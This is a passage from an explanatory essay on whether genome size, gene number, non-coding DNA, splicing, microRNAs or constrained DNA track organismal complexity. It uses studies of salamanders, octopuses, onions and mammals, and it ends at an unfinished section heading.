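### Small populations and weak selection

Michael Lynch and John Conery proposed in 2003 that population size decides how much extra DNA a species accumulates. On their account extra DNA is slightly harmful, because every added base pair is another place where a mutation could go wrong, for instance by creating a false signal that disrupts a nearby gene. Whether selection can remove a slightly harmful insertion depends on

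Nₑ × s

where s is the fraction by which the insertion reduces its carriers' reproduction, and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population in which chance would have as much influence as it does in the real one. If the product is well above 1, selection removes the insertion. If it is around 1 or less, chance decides, and some harmful insertions spread to the whole species.

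Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, give an effective population size (Nₑ) of about 20,000 for humans and 88 million for *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a single-celled pond organism. If an insertion reduces its carrier's offspring by one in a million, Nₑ multiplied by that reduction is 0.02 for humans and 88 for *Paramecium*, so selection is too weak to reliably remove the insertion in humans but strong enough in *Paramecium*. Large animals with small populations should therefore collect junk DNA that microbes get rid of, which fits the broad pattern of small genomes in microbes and larger ones in mammals.

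The correlation between population size and genome size largely disappears after correcting for shared ancestry. In 63 species of animals and plants, Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that effective population size accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in genome size in a simple comparison, but only 2 per cent, which is not statistically significant, once they took relatedness into account. Mammals have small populations and fairly large genomes, while insects mostly have large populations and small genomes. If each group inherited both traits from its ancestors, comparing dozens of mammals with dozens of insects provides little more evidence than comparing one mammal with one insect.

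Marino's team reached the same result with a different measure. They estimated the long-term strength of selection from the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations that have become fixed in a species. When selection is weak, more harmful protein changes become fixed and the ratio rises. As expected, the ratio was higher in larger and longer-lived animals. It accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in genome size in a simple comparison, but almost none after the correction. Within single groups, the trend weakly matched the prediction in fishes and tended to go against it in mammals.

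That sample included no salamanders or lungfishes, which have giant genomes. *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* (Rios-Carlos, Segovia-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen salamander species with genomes from 12.4 to 87.2 picograms, or about 12 to 85 Gb. All have thirteen pairs of chromosomes. However long a chromosome is, it usually recombines only once or twice when an animal makes eggs or sperm, so with the same number of chromosomes, a genome seven times larger should have about a seventh as much recombination per base pair. Neighbouring genes would then tend to be inherited together, making it harder for selection to act on one without the other. This is a second reason to expect weak selection in large genomes.

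Rios-Carlos's team used the same ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations. Of 207 genes, 166 showed no difference between species with large and small genomes. Among the rest, the ratio was higher in the large genomes for 21 genes and in the small ones for 20. A second comparison, of 763 genes in six species from the two extremes of genome size, found a higher ratio in the large genomes for 104 genes and in the small ones for 14, as the hypothesis predicts. But a high ratio can result from selection for new variants as well as from relaxed selection. A test that separates the two causes found selection relaxed in 18 genes of the large-genomed species and intensified in 40. The sample is small, but the hypothesis predicts that a sevenfold difference in DNA would have a clearer effect than this.

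*Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution* defends Lynch and Conery's hypothesis against earlier critics, objecting that the hypothesis is about mutation rates as well as population sizes and that the critics offer no alternative. The first point is fair, but mutation rates vary much less among eukaryotes than population sizes do, so including them is unlikely to make the original claim work. One possible alternative is a model from *The mode and tempo of genome size evolution in eukaryotes* (2007), in which genomes change in proportion to their current size, since a genome with more elements has more that can copy themselves and more that can disappear. If a lineage's genome size is repeatedly multiplied by a random factor, sometimes above 1 and sometimes below, most lineages end up with modest genomes and a few with enormous ones, which is the distribution that surveys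 find. The model doesn't require strong selection against large genomes, but it doesn't explain why salamanders in particular drifted towards them.

The case for junk DNA requires only that extra DNA usually reduces fitness too little for selection to remove it as fast as it arises. It does not depend on the population-size hypothesis.

### The onion test

Gregory posted the onion test on his blog in April 2007, and he and Palazzo set it out in a 2014 paper, according to Genetics Unzipped's *the onion test*. Under the test, anyone who proposes a universal function for non-coding DNA, such as regulating genes or protecting them from mutation, should ask whether the proposal explains "why an onion needs about five times more non-coding DNA" for that function than a human does.

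The argument goes back to the early 1950s, when Alfred Mirsky and Hans Ris noted that a cell of *Amphiuma*, an eel-like salamander, has 70 times as much DNA as a chicken cell. T. Ryan Gregory later made a similar argument using onions, because few people assume that an onion needs more DNA than a human does, and because onions have close relatives with genomes of very different sizes.

The test is much harder to pass when it compares the onion with its close relatives, which also avoids any argument about whether onions are simpler than people. In the genus *Allium*, *A. altyncolicum* has 7 picograms of DNA (about 6.8 Gb), the onion has 17 (16.6 Gb) and ramsons, or wild garlic, has 31.5 (30.8 Gb). These plants live in fairly similar ways. Whatever non-coding DNA does, either ramsons needs 24 Gb more of it than *A. altyncolicum*, the equivalent of about eight human genomes, or at least 78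 per cent of the ramsons genome is dispensable.

Plants often double their chromosomes, but this does not explain the onion's large genome, because the onion is diploid. Sandwalk (2014), a blog by the biochemist Larry Moran, reproduces a passage in which Palazzo and Gregory point out that polyploidy does not cause the range in genome size within *Allium*. Polyploidy would not give the extra DNA a function either, since the second copy of a genome is at first only a duplicate.

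A better reply is that the amount of DNA matters but its sequence does not. Bulk DNA may set the size of the nucleus and therefore of the cell, and different species may do best with cells of different sizes. This idea can pass the onion test because it does not require the onion to have more to regulate. Its supporters would still have to explain what ramsons gain from having four and a half times as much DNA as *A. altyncolicum*. The idea also undermines the use of genome length as a measure of information, because if any sequence of the right length would serve, the sequence holds no information.

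Others point to transposable elements that have acquired useful roles, usually by regulating a nearby gene. There are real cases, and there may be many more. Gregory answers that a function for a few per cent of the genome is not evidence of a function for the rest.

Some critics accept that simple organisms can have bloated genomes but maintain that no complex organism has an unusually small one, which would suggest that complexity requires a good deal of non-coding DNA. The Finch and Pea cites two counterexamples, the pufferfish, which it takes from Doolittle, and the bladderwort *Utricularia gibba*. The bladderwort is a flowering plant that traps small water animals, and its genome is about 80 Mb, some 200 times smaller than the onion's. It has no true roots, so it could be called a simplified plant. The pufferfish is a stronger counterexample because it has a brain, a skeleton and the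 usual vertebrate organs with an eighth as much DNA as a human. Neither species proves that the extra human DNA is useless, since humans could in principle use it for things that a pufferfish does not do. Settling that question requires evidence from the human genome itself. Moran nonetheless considers the comparison of genome sizes the best evidence that junk DNA exists (Sandwalk, *what does bladderwort genome tell us*, 2013).

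### How much of the human genome is functional

In 2012 ENCODE, a large consortium that catalogues the working parts of the human genome, announced that 80 per cent of the genome had a biochemical function. *Well-characterized sequence features of eukaryote genomes* contrasts that figure with the traditional view that more than 90 per cent is non-functional. Most of the gap comes from the definition of "functional". ENCODE counted any stretch of DNA that took part in at least one biochemical event, such as producing RNA or binding a protein, in at least one type of cell. Gregory and others count only DNA that helps the organism survive or reproduce, so that selection would act against its loss.

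Biochemical activity is a poor guide to that kind of function, because transposable elements can be active without doing anything for the organism. A retrotransposon can spread only if the cell copies it into RNA. In the Australian lungfish, Meyer's team detected RNA from 61 per cent of the transposable elements they checked, and took it as a sign that the genome is still expanding. By ENCODE's criterion, the same RNA would count as evidence of function.

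Researchers usually measure the narrower kind of function by constraint. They line up the genomes of many species and look for stretches that have changed more slowly than expected by chance. Mutations occur as often in those stretches as anywhere else, so if fewer survive there, selection must be removing them. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 8 per cent of the human genome is constrained, and the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, put the share near 11 per cent in 2023. That is about 60 to 80 megabytes of a 750-megabyte genome.

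Estimates based on evolutionary constraint miss some functional DNA. A sequence that became useful only recently in human evolution has had little time to stand out as slow to change, and DNA that matters only for its bulk would never do so. The true functional share may be somewhat higher, but even three times the lower estimate would leave three quarters of the genome without a known use.

As much as 70 per cent of the fruit fly genome may be under selection, according to a figure that Lewin and Eyre-Walker cite. That would be about 0.13 Gb of DNA, compared with 0.24 Gb in humans if 8 per cent of the human genome is under selection. The human genome is about seventeen times the size of the fly's, but the amount of DNA that selection appears to maintain is only about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods.

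### Why compression does not find the functional part

Kurzweil's estimate relied on lossless compression, which saves space by finding repetition. A program can store a family of recent transposable elements as one full sequence, a list of positions and a note of the few letters at which each copy differs. If a copy differs from the family's original sequence at a fraction d of its positions, the differences cost

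H(d) + d × log₂ 3 bits per base pair, where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d).

H(d) is the number of bits per base pair needed to record which positions have changed, and log₂ 3 is the number needed at each changed position to record which of the three other letters replaced the old one. At 1 per cent difference the total is about 0.1 bits per base pair, a twentieth of the 2 bits that a raw base pair takes. At 15 per cent it is about 0.85 bits, and at 30 per cent about 1.4. As the copies decay further, the total approaches 2 bits and compression saves nothing. The formula also overstates how well a compression program would do, because the program must first recognise that a worn copy belongs to a family. Even specialised searches can miss such copies, which may be why a quarter of the Australian lungfish genome was identified as repetitive only on the second pass.

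Compression does not distinguish functional DNA from junk. Most genes occur only once or a few times and their letters look irregular, so a program can shorten them only slightly. The compressed file therefore keeps the genes and most of the old, decayed junk but drops the recent junk. A long string of random letters would be the hardest sequence to compress, yet it would do nothing in a cell.

Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is also too low for lossless compression. Recognisable transposable elements make up 45 per cent of the human genome. Even if a program could shrink all of them to nothing, the other 55 per cent would take up about 410 megabytes, and much of that is probably older copies that have changed too much to recognise. His figure is close to the 60 to 80 megabytes of constrained DNA, but that DNA can be identified only by comparison with other species.

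## The case that genes or regulatory DNA track complexity

Even if most of the DNA in a large genome does nothing, some smaller part might still track complexity closely. Biologists have tested protein-coding genes, the share of DNA that is non-coding, the amount of gene regulation and the DNA that selection preserves. Most of these biologists measure complexity by the number of cell types, which is a poor guide to cognitive capacity, so even a strong correlation would be only a first step towards linking the genome to cognition.

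### Gene number

Taft and Mattick, in *Increasing biological complexity is positively correlated with the relative genome-wide expansion*, report that early predictions of the human gene count ranged from 40,000 to 120,000. The first genome sequences lowered the estimate to at most 30,000. *The Primary Role of Noncoding RNA in the Pathogenesis of Cancer* gives a more recent count of about 20,000, compared with 19,700 for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons. The fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and can learn smells, has fewer genes than the worm.

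| Organism | Genome size (Gb) | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.18 | 14,000 |
| Nematode | 0.1 | 19,700 |
| Human | 3 | 20,000 |
| Mouse | 2.6 | 22,000 |
| Water flea, *Daphnia pulex* | 0.2 | 31,000, later 18,000 |
| Bread wheat | 16 | 107,000 |

These counts come from programs that search a sequence for features typical of genes, and they are sometimes revised. The team that first sequenced the water flea reported about 31,000 genes, but a better assembly in 2017 cut the number to about 18,000. Wheat's total is high because bread wheat combines the genomes of three ancestral grasses, each with about 35,000 genes. Even one of those genomes has more genes than the human genome. The single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila* also has more genes than a human, according to *Long Non-Coding RNAs in Metabolic Organs and Energy Homeostasis*.

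In 2002 Matthew Hahn and Gregory Wray named this mismatch the "G-value paradox", after the C-value paradox. They doubted that it was a real paradox and preferred to speak of an "I-value", the information content of a genome, but did not measure it. *The relationship between proteome size, structural disorder and organism complexity*, which notes their doubt, instead measures protein-coding content by adding up the amino acids in the longest protein from each gene. When plants are excluded, the number of cell types rises with roughly the fourth power of that total. Doubling the protein-coding content would then go with sixteen times as many cell types, and overestimating the content by 20 per cent would double the predicted number. Even if the relationship is real, it is too steep to be much use for comparing two species.

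The link between amino-acid total and number of cell types may not be robust either. Chen, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Differential Transcript Coverage Reveals a Strong Relationship between Alternative Splicing*, tested the same total in 24 species, including plants. It accounted for almost none of the variation in the number of cell types, and for 9 per cent after they corrected for relatedness among the species. Gene number did no better without that correction, but it accounted for 34 per cent when they kept only animals and fungi.

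One reason gene number doesn't track complexity may be that an organism can gain functions without gaining genes. *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* describes circuits in which the same genes perform several functions.

### The non-coding share

Ryan Taft, Michael Pheasant and John Mattick claimed in *The relationship between non-protein-coding DNA and eukaryotic complexity* (2007) that "the relative amount of non-protein-coding sequence increases consistently with complexity". They suggested that the added sequence consists of switches that control nearby genes and genes for RNAs that regulate other genes. They also reported that genes with a large amount of intron sequence are unusually common among those most active in the nervous system.

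The measure is the share of the haploid genome that does not code for protein. Polyploidy does not affect it, because doubling the genome doubles both the noncoding length and the total length. In the earlier version of the analysis, Taft and Mattick calculated this share for 85 sequenced genomes. It ran from 0.05 to 0.24 in bacteria and archaea, from 0.26 to 0.52 in single-celled eukaryotes, and from 0.62 upwards in multicellular organisms. Plants fell between 0.71 and 0.80, invertebrates between 0.74 and 0.93, and vertebrates between 0.89 and 0.98, with humans at the top. Neither genome size nor gene number separates these broad groups so cleanly, which is the best evidence for the measure.

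However, 67 of the 85 species in the sample were bacteria or archaea, and only three were vertebrates (the pufferfish, the mouse and the human). Their ratios rise in that order, but so do their genome sizes. The sample included no amphibians or lungfish, partly because researchers had sequenced few eukaryotes by then and tended to start with small genomes. In *Is most of the human genome functional*, on Science 2.0, Gregory called the data Mattick presents "extremely selective". *A meta-analysis of the genomic and transcriptomic composition of complex life* (Liu, Mattick and Taft, 2013) later extended the analysis to 1,627 prokaryotic and 153 eukaryotic genomes.

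More species do not cure a problem in the arithmetic. If C is the length of the coding sequence and G the size of the genome,

non-coding ratio = 1 − C / G.

Vertebrates have similar amounts of coding sequence, roughly 40 Mb, so ranking them by non-coding share is almost the same as ranking them by genome size. The table uses 40 Mb throughout.

| Vertebrate | Genome size (Gb) | Non-coding ratio |
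|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | 0.4 | 0.900 |
| Mouse | 2.6 | 0.985 |
| Human | 3 | 0.987 |
| Opossum | 3.5 | 0.989 |
| Axolotl | 32 | 0.999 |
| Australian lungfish | 43 | 0.999 |

The ratio of noncoding to total DNA cannot exceed 1, and the human ratio is already within 0.013 of that limit. An axolotl has ten times as much DNA as a human, but its ratio is higher only in the second decimal place, so it looks like a small anomaly on a graph even though it ranks above the human. The lungfish has more genes than a human, but doubling its coding sequence to 80 Mb would lower its ratio only to 0.998.

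Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, attribute the giant genomes, which they call "upward exceptions", to polyploidy or varying loads of transposable elements rather than to greater genetic complexity. They grant that the trend "proves nothing", but argue that only a downward exception, a complex organism with unusually little non-coding DNA, could refute it, and that no such organism is known.

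Polyploidy cannot explain the excess, because doubling a genome leaves the ratio unchanged and because the giant salamanders and lungfishes have not recently doubled their genomes. Transposable elements explain most of it. But Mattick and Dinger argue in the same paper that biologists are wrong to assume that transposon-derived sequence in the human genome is mostly useless. They need a reason to count such sequence in humans but discount it in lungfishes, and they don't give one. Discounting it in every species does not restore the ranking either. About 10 per cent of the Australian lungfish genome is not recognisably repetitive, and that part alone is 4.3 Gb, larger than the entire human genome.

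Taft and Mattick's data already included a possible downward exception, since the mosquito *Anopheles* has a higher ratio of non-coding to total DNA than the pufferfish, a vertebrate with a far larger brain. They attributed this to repeats and advised reading the ratios only as broad bands. Those bands may be real, but they separate bacteria from yeasts and yeasts from animals. *Non-Coding RNA*, a review from 2026, still uses them, with about 12 per cent non-coding DNA in prokaryotes, 25 to 50 per cent in simple eukaryotes, and more than 50 per cent in complex fungi, plants and animals, a band that includes both onions and humans.

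### Alternative splicing

Most animal genes have several coding stretches, called exons, separated by noncoding stretches called introns. Through alternative splicing, a cell can join a gene's exons in different combinations and so make several proteins from one gene. A species could therefore build more kinds of cell with the same number of genes.

Testing this across species is hard because researchers find more variants when they sequence more RNA, and they sequence far more from humans and mice than from most animals. To correct for this, Chen's team took each gene with more than ten sequenced RNA fragments, drew ten at random, counted the splicing events, and averaged the counts over 100 draws. They began with 39 million fragments from 112 species and kept the 47 species with enough data. The average ranged from 0.09 events per gene in a malaria parasite to 5.35 in humans. It accounted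 for 83 per cent of the variation in the number of cell types, more than any other feature they tested, and correcting for relatedness between species barely changed this.

Uneven sequencing effort still affected the result. The number of fragments available for a species accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in splicing and 41 per cent of the variation in cell types, the latter presumably because biologists also look harder for cell types in the species they study most. Humans, for instance, have more recorded cell types than chimpanzees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to closer study of humans. Once they removed the effect of sequencing effort, the share of variation in cell types that splicing accounted for fell from 83 to 47 per cent.

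A correlation of that size would still be interesting if the variants had functions, but many of them may be splicing errors. Animals with many cell types tend to be large and to have small effective populations, so by Lynch and Conery's reasoning slightly faulty splicing signals should persist in them and cause more errors. Bénitière, Necsulea and Duret (2024) tested this explanation in *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy*, using 3,496 RNA samples from 15 vertebrate and 38 insect species. They compared the same set of about a thousand genes in every species and measured how often splicing departed from each gene's usual pattern. The rate ranged from 0.8 per cent in a Hawaiian fruit fly to 3.8 per cent in a leafcutter bee, with humans at 3.4 per cent. Larger and longer-lived animals had higher rates, as the error explanation predicts, both among insects and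 among vertebrates.

They also found a way to tell errors from useful variants. Cells read the protein code three letters at a time, so a variant that adds or drops a number of letters not divisible by three garbles everything after it. By chance, one variant in three would avoid this. Among variants that make up less than 1 per cent of a gene's output, 30 to 40 per cent avoid it, which is close to chance, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of the most abundant variants. So the rare variants, which are the great majority, look like errors. The abundant ones probably include many useful variants, but splicing of that kind tends to be less frequent in complex species. If splicing made organisms complex, it should be more frequent in them.

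Mi, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript diversity reflects deleterious RNA processing errors shaped by population size*, reached the same conclusion from 75 animal species. They compared brain with brain and ovary with ovary across dozens of species, whereas the earlier study pooled tissues in its main analysis and compared separate organs in only seven vertebrates. Their results also seem to contradict part of the original case for useful splicing. Chen's team found more splicing in highly active genes in the four species it studied, but the error explanation predicts less, because mistakes in those genes do more harm. Mi's team found less splicing in highly active genes in 158 of 166 samples. The two teams measured splicing differently, so their results may not directly conflict, but the newer evidence is much broader.

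It is uncertain whether any link with cell types remains after controlling for population size and the relatedness of species. Chen's team found a link after controlling for population size in twelve species. Mi and colleagues object that the measure of population size Chen's team used also depends on mutation rate. Using a better measure, also in twelve species, they found a positive relationship, but it was not statistically significant once they accounted for relatedness. Twelve species are too few to settle the matter.

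### MicroRNAs and the octopus

Octopuses, squids and cuttlefishes have the largest nervous systems among invertebrates, and their nervous systems evolved separately from those of vertebrates. If large brains need a particular kind of genetic material, it should appear in both groups. Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues (2022), in *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain*, looked for it by sequencing RNA from 18 tissues of the common octopus. The octopus had about as much alternative splicing as other invertebrates, but it stood out for its microRNAs, which bind to a gene's messenger RNA and reduce the protein made from it.

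Researchers found 164 microRNA genes in the octopus, grouped into 138 families. That is more families than in the chicken (107), the clawed frog (106) or the zebrafish (100). Ninety of the families arose after the octopus and oyster lines split, while the oyster genus gained only five in the same period. Because weak RNA signals are easily mistaken for microRNAs, the team accepted a new family only if a second octopus species also had it.

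The new microRNAs are mainly active in nervous tissue. The team traced 43 microRNA families to the common ancestor of octopuses and squids, and 34 of these were most active in a neural tissue, where their levels averaged 13 times those in other tissues. Deeper sequencing of the neural samples does not explain this pattern, because a sucker sample with 50 million sequenced fragments yielded a smaller share of the new microRNAs than a brain sample with 30 million. The messenger RNA sequences that the new microRNAs bind also differ less between the two octopus species than comparable sequences do, which suggests that selection preserves them.

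MicroRNA expansion is a better candidate than the others because it concerns brains directly. But the comparison rests on only two expansions, in vertebrates and in cephalopods, and the octopus line changed in other ways too. *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization* reports hundreds of new gene clusters in a squid, some of them especially active in its nervous system, and attributes the cephalopod brain to genome rearrangement. Nobody has yet shown which of these changes mattered, or whether an octopus without the new microRNAs would be less able.

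Evidence from species that lost microRNAs is also mixed. *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits*, a comparison of 25 species, reports that thorny-headed worms have lost about 85 per cent of their microRNAs and much of their body structure. But they have also lost about half of a standard set of animal genes, and they are parasites, which often evolve simpler bodies. *Loss of multiple micro-RNAs uncovers multi-level restructuring of gene regulation in rodents* reports that the group that includes mice and rats has lost 15 microRNA families without gaining new ones to compensate. Yet rats do well enough on learning tasks that psychologists have used them in experiments for a century.

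Even if microRNAs turn out to be essential to complex brains, they occupy almost no space in the genome. Each microRNA gene needs about 80 base pairs, so all 164 in the octopus need about 13,000, or 3 kilobytes. Zolotarov and colleagues examined 10,053 conserved binding sites of eight letters each, which add another 20 kilobytes. The octopus genome is about 2.7 Gb, or 675 megabytes, so adding these sequences would not noticeably change its length.

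### Functional DNA in mice, chimpanzees and humans

Constrained DNA is the most natural candidate for a measure that tracks complexity, because it excludes most junk DNA and includes regulatory DNA as well as genes. In the broadest comparisons, it does seem to track complexity. Meader and colleagues estimated in 2010 that 200 to 300 Mb of the human genome is under selection, against 56 to 66 Mb in the fruit fly. They suggested that the number of functional bases might match intuitions about complexity better than genome size or gene number does. Other estimates for the fly are up to about twice as high, so the human total could be about two to five times the fly's.

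The advantage disappears among mammals. The consortium that published the mouse genome in 2002 found human counterparts for about 99 per cent of mouse genes. Regulatory DNA is less similar. Of the 8 per cent of the human genome that Rands and colleagues found constrained, only about a quarter (2.2 per cent of the genome, or 66 Mb) has stayed constrained in both lineages since they separated. The rest is functional in humans but either lost its function in the mouse line or acquired it in the human one. This turnover changes which sequences are functional but not necessarily how many there are. Meader's estimate comes from comparing many pairs of mammals and extrapolating back to zero divergence, so it should apply to a mouse about as well as to a human.

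Researchers commonly use the rate at which ancient transposable elements change to estimate how fast DNA changes by chance. Mattick and Dinger argue that if those elements have functions, this method underestimates how much of the rest of the genome is functional. Mattick and Pheasant had gone further in *Raising the estimate of functional human sequences*, suggesting that non-coding DNA may hold the instructions for the placenta and for a highly developed brain, particularly the human one. They said the available evidence could not rule out that most of the human genome is functional. Gregory replied that this is no reason to think it plausible. Counting more DNA as functional would not help to separate humans from mice anyway, because mice also have transposable elements and their genome is nearly as long as the human one.

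So two species with roughly equal amounts of functional DNA can have very different brains. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's, but that difference does not require many more genetic instructions. Cells multiply by dividing in two, and 1,200 is a little more than ten doublings, so prolonging the phase in which the brain's founder cells divide would account for most of the difference. That might take only a few adjustments to the signals that end the phase. This is a simplification, since human and mouse brains also differ in their cell types and wiring, but it shows that the number of neurons depends only weakly on the amount of functional DNA.

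Comparing humans with chimpanzees is a stricter test. The consortium that published the chimpanzee genome in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences from the human genome, or 1.2 per cent of the positions that line up. If these were spread evenly, 8 per cent of them, about 2.8 million, would lie in constrained DNA. The real number must be lower, because selection removes many changes there. About half of the differences that remain arose in the chimpanzee lineage, and many of the rest probably have no noticeable effect. Proteins contain even fewer differences. The typical protein differs by two amino acids between the species, and 29 per cent are identical.

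The formula for compressing copies that differ slightly gives about 0.11 bits per base pair at a 1.2 per cent difference. A complete list of the single-letter differences would therefore take about 42 megabytes, and the part in constrained DNA less than 3.4 megabytes. Neither figure includes insertions, deletions and duplicated stretches, which are considerable. Yoo and colleagues published complete ape genomes in 2025 and found that at least 12.5 per cent of an ape genome would not line up one-to-one with another's. Much of that is repetitive, but duplications can also create new genes.

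Substituting a single letter of DNA leaves the genome the same length but can have large effects on the developing brain. The gene *ARHGAP11B*, which only humans and their extinct relatives have, arose from a duplication. A later change of one letter, from C to G, created a new splice site that removes 55 letters from the gene's message and so gives the protein a different ending. When researchers put the gene into mouse embryos, the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and parts of the normally smooth mouse cortex folded. Substitutions have also accumulated in *HAR1*, a stretch of 118 base pairs that differs at only two positions between chickens and chimpanzees, which last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago. It has changed at 18 positions on the human line since the split from chimpanzees. *HAR1* is active in the developing human cortex, though nobody knows what the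 changes did.

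## The case that DNA content affects brains through cell size

Changing one letter of DNA can alter a brain by changing what the sequence specifies, but DNA may also affect a brain simply by taking up room. Cells with more DNA have larger nuclei, cells with larger nuclei are usually larger overall, and larger cells divide more slowly. Biologists call this a nucleotypic effect, meaning an effect of the amount of DNA, whatever its sequence. If the effect is strong, a large genome physically burdens the brain, and animals with more DNA should tend to have less cognitive capacity.

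For a piece of brain tissue, the number of neurons is

N = f × V / v

where V is the volume of the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies (the rounded parts that contain the nuclei), f is the fraction of that volume that the cell bodies fill, and v is the average volume of one cell body. If v is proportional to genome size and the other two quantities stay fixed, an animal with twice as much DNA has half as many neurons. A larger brain or tighter packing can make up the loss, though only so far, because the tissue also needs space for fibres, supporting cells and blood vessels.

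Rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, have a fixed number of cells, about 1,000, so larger cells should make a larger body. *Linking genome size variation to population phenotypic variation within the rotifer* reports that, in a single natural population of *Brachionus asplanchnoidis*, rotifers with larger genomes had larger bodies and eggs and took longer to develop as embryos. Amphibian embryos with larger cells, by contrast, mostly keep each organ near its usual size and build it from fewer cells, so a larger genome could affect their brains.

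### Salamander brains

Salamander genomes range from about 14 to 120 Gb, according to Sun and Mueller, so salamanders are well suited to studying nucleotypic effects. In *Miniaturization in plethodontid salamanders*, Roth, Rottluff and colleagues (1990) studied seven species of lungless salamander, all of which hunt by sight. For each species, they measured brain volume in five animals and counted neurons in the visual parts of the brain in another six.

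| Species | Genome size (Gb) | Brain volume (mm³) | Mean diameter of neuron cell body (µm) | Neurons in the visual regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Desmognathus ochrophaeus* | 14 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 144,000 |
| *Eurycea bislineata* | 20 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 131,000 |
| *Plethodon cinereus* | 22 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 130,000 |
| *Thorius narisovalis* | 25 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 58,000 |
| *Batrachoseps attenuatus* | 36 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 90,000 |
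| *Bolitoglossa subpalmata* | 67 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 136,000 |
| *Hydromantes italicus* | 75 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 187,000 |

The ranking by genome size and the ranking by neuron size are identical. *Hydromantes* has 5.2 times as much DNA as *Desmognathus*, and the average cell body is about six times larger, at 2,310 cubic micrometres against 367. Its brain is nearly six times the size but has only 30 per cent more neurons in the visual regions. *Bolitoglossa* has a brain more than three times as large as that of *Desmognathus* and slightly fewer visual neurons. (The counts include some supporting cells and some neurons that do not serve vision, so the true numbers are lower for every species.)

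The species with large cells also have more tightly packed cells. Cell bodies fill 14 to 20 per cent of the midbrain's grey matter in the first three species in the table and 25 to 33 per cent in the other four. Relatedness is a problem here too, because those four species are all bolitoglossines, one branch of the family, and the difference in packing may have evolved only once. The evidence for a link between genome size and cell size is stronger, since the link holds within each group as well as between them.

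In *Cell size predicts morphological complexity in the brains of frogs and salamanders*, Roth, Blanke and Wake (1994) examined the arrangement of neurons rather than their number. They studied the tectum, the roof of the midbrain and an amphibian's main visual centre. In some species it has several distinct layers of cells, while in others most of the cells lie in a single mass beside the fluid-filled cavity where neurons form. Frogs with small cells had more complex tecta than frogs with large cells, regardless of body or brain size. In salamanders body size mattered too, and small salamanders with large cells had the simplest tecta.

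Roth and Walkowiak (2015), in *The Influence of Genome and Cell Size on Brain Morphology in Amphibians*, explain the pattern by proposing that large cells slow the growth and specialisation of nervous tissue, leaving the adult brain less complex than those of its ancestors. If they are right, the parts that develop last should be the most reduced. They report that the main hearing centre and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, are more reduced than the tectum, which develops earlier. The reduction is also greater in salamanders and caecilians (legless burrowing amphibians) than in frogs, which have smaller genomes and cells.

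Describing salamander brains as reduced assumes that the ancestors of salamanders had more complex brains. The evidence that they did comes from more distant relatives. Roth, Nishikawa and colleagues, in *Paedomorphosis and simplification in the nervous system of salamanders*, compared 23 features of the nervous system across vertebrates and concluded that 19 had become simpler in salamanders. Many are less developed than in sharks and bony fishes, whose lineages split off earlier, and a few are even simpler than in jawless fishes. It is much more likely that salamanders lost this complexity than that all the other groups gained it separately.

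But an anatomically simple tectum need not make an animal a worse hunter or a slower learner. Roth, Nishikawa and Wake point out in *Genome size, secondary simplification, and the evolution of the brain in salamanders* that the bolitoglossines, which have the simplest visual systems among salamanders, catch prey with a tongue they can shoot out of the mouth, and that some are agile and even acrobatic.

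### *Thorius*, a salamander near the limit

The salamanders of the Mexican genus *Thorius* are among the smallest land vertebrates, and some mature at under 15 millimetres from snout to vent. The genome of *T. narisovalis* is modest for a salamander but eight times as long as the human genome. Few neurons fit in a very small head when they are fairly large, and Roth and colleagues found adjustments to all three quantities in the formula.

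- **The volume V.** The brain takes up 12 per cent of the head in *Thorius* and 4 per cent in *Hydromantes*, the largest of the seven species. The visual regions take up 37 per cent of the brain, against 29 per cent, and the fluid-filled cavities are proportionally smaller.
- **The packing f.** Cell bodies fill 27 to 32 per cent of the midbrain's grey matter, about twice the share in *Eurycea*.
- **The cell volume v.** The genome is 27 per cent smaller than the estimated genome of the bolitoglossines' common ancestor. Roth's team could not tell whether it shrank before the body did or along with it.

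*Thorius* has a brain about a ninth the size of that of *Hydromantes*, but nearly a third as many neurons in its visual regions. Its eyes are large for its head, with a higher proportion of small light-sensing cells, packed more densely.

These adjustments seem to work. Even small lungless salamanders can detect prey the size of a fruit fly from tens of centimetres away. *Thorius* does this with about 35,000 neurons in its tectum, while the edible frog has, by a rough estimate, 800,000. So a twentyfold difference in neuron number produces nowhere near a twentyfold difference in this skill.

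The adjustments favour vision, however, and other abilities may have suffered as a result. The forebrain, on which vertebrates rely for much of their learning and memory, makes up 45 per cent of the brain in *Thorius* and 57 per cent in *Hydromantes*. Its volume is sixteen times smaller in *Thorius* than in *Hydromantes*, while the visual regions are only ten times smaller. Roth's team did not count forebrain neurons or test learning. If having few neurons does reduce a salamander's cognitive capacity, as opposed to its eyesight, the effect would more likely be found in the forebrain.

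Roth's team doubts that lungless salamanders could get much smaller without first evolving smaller genomes and cells, because the animals would start to lose their sight. If they are right, cell size constrains the evolution of small animals.

### Polyploid newts in a maze

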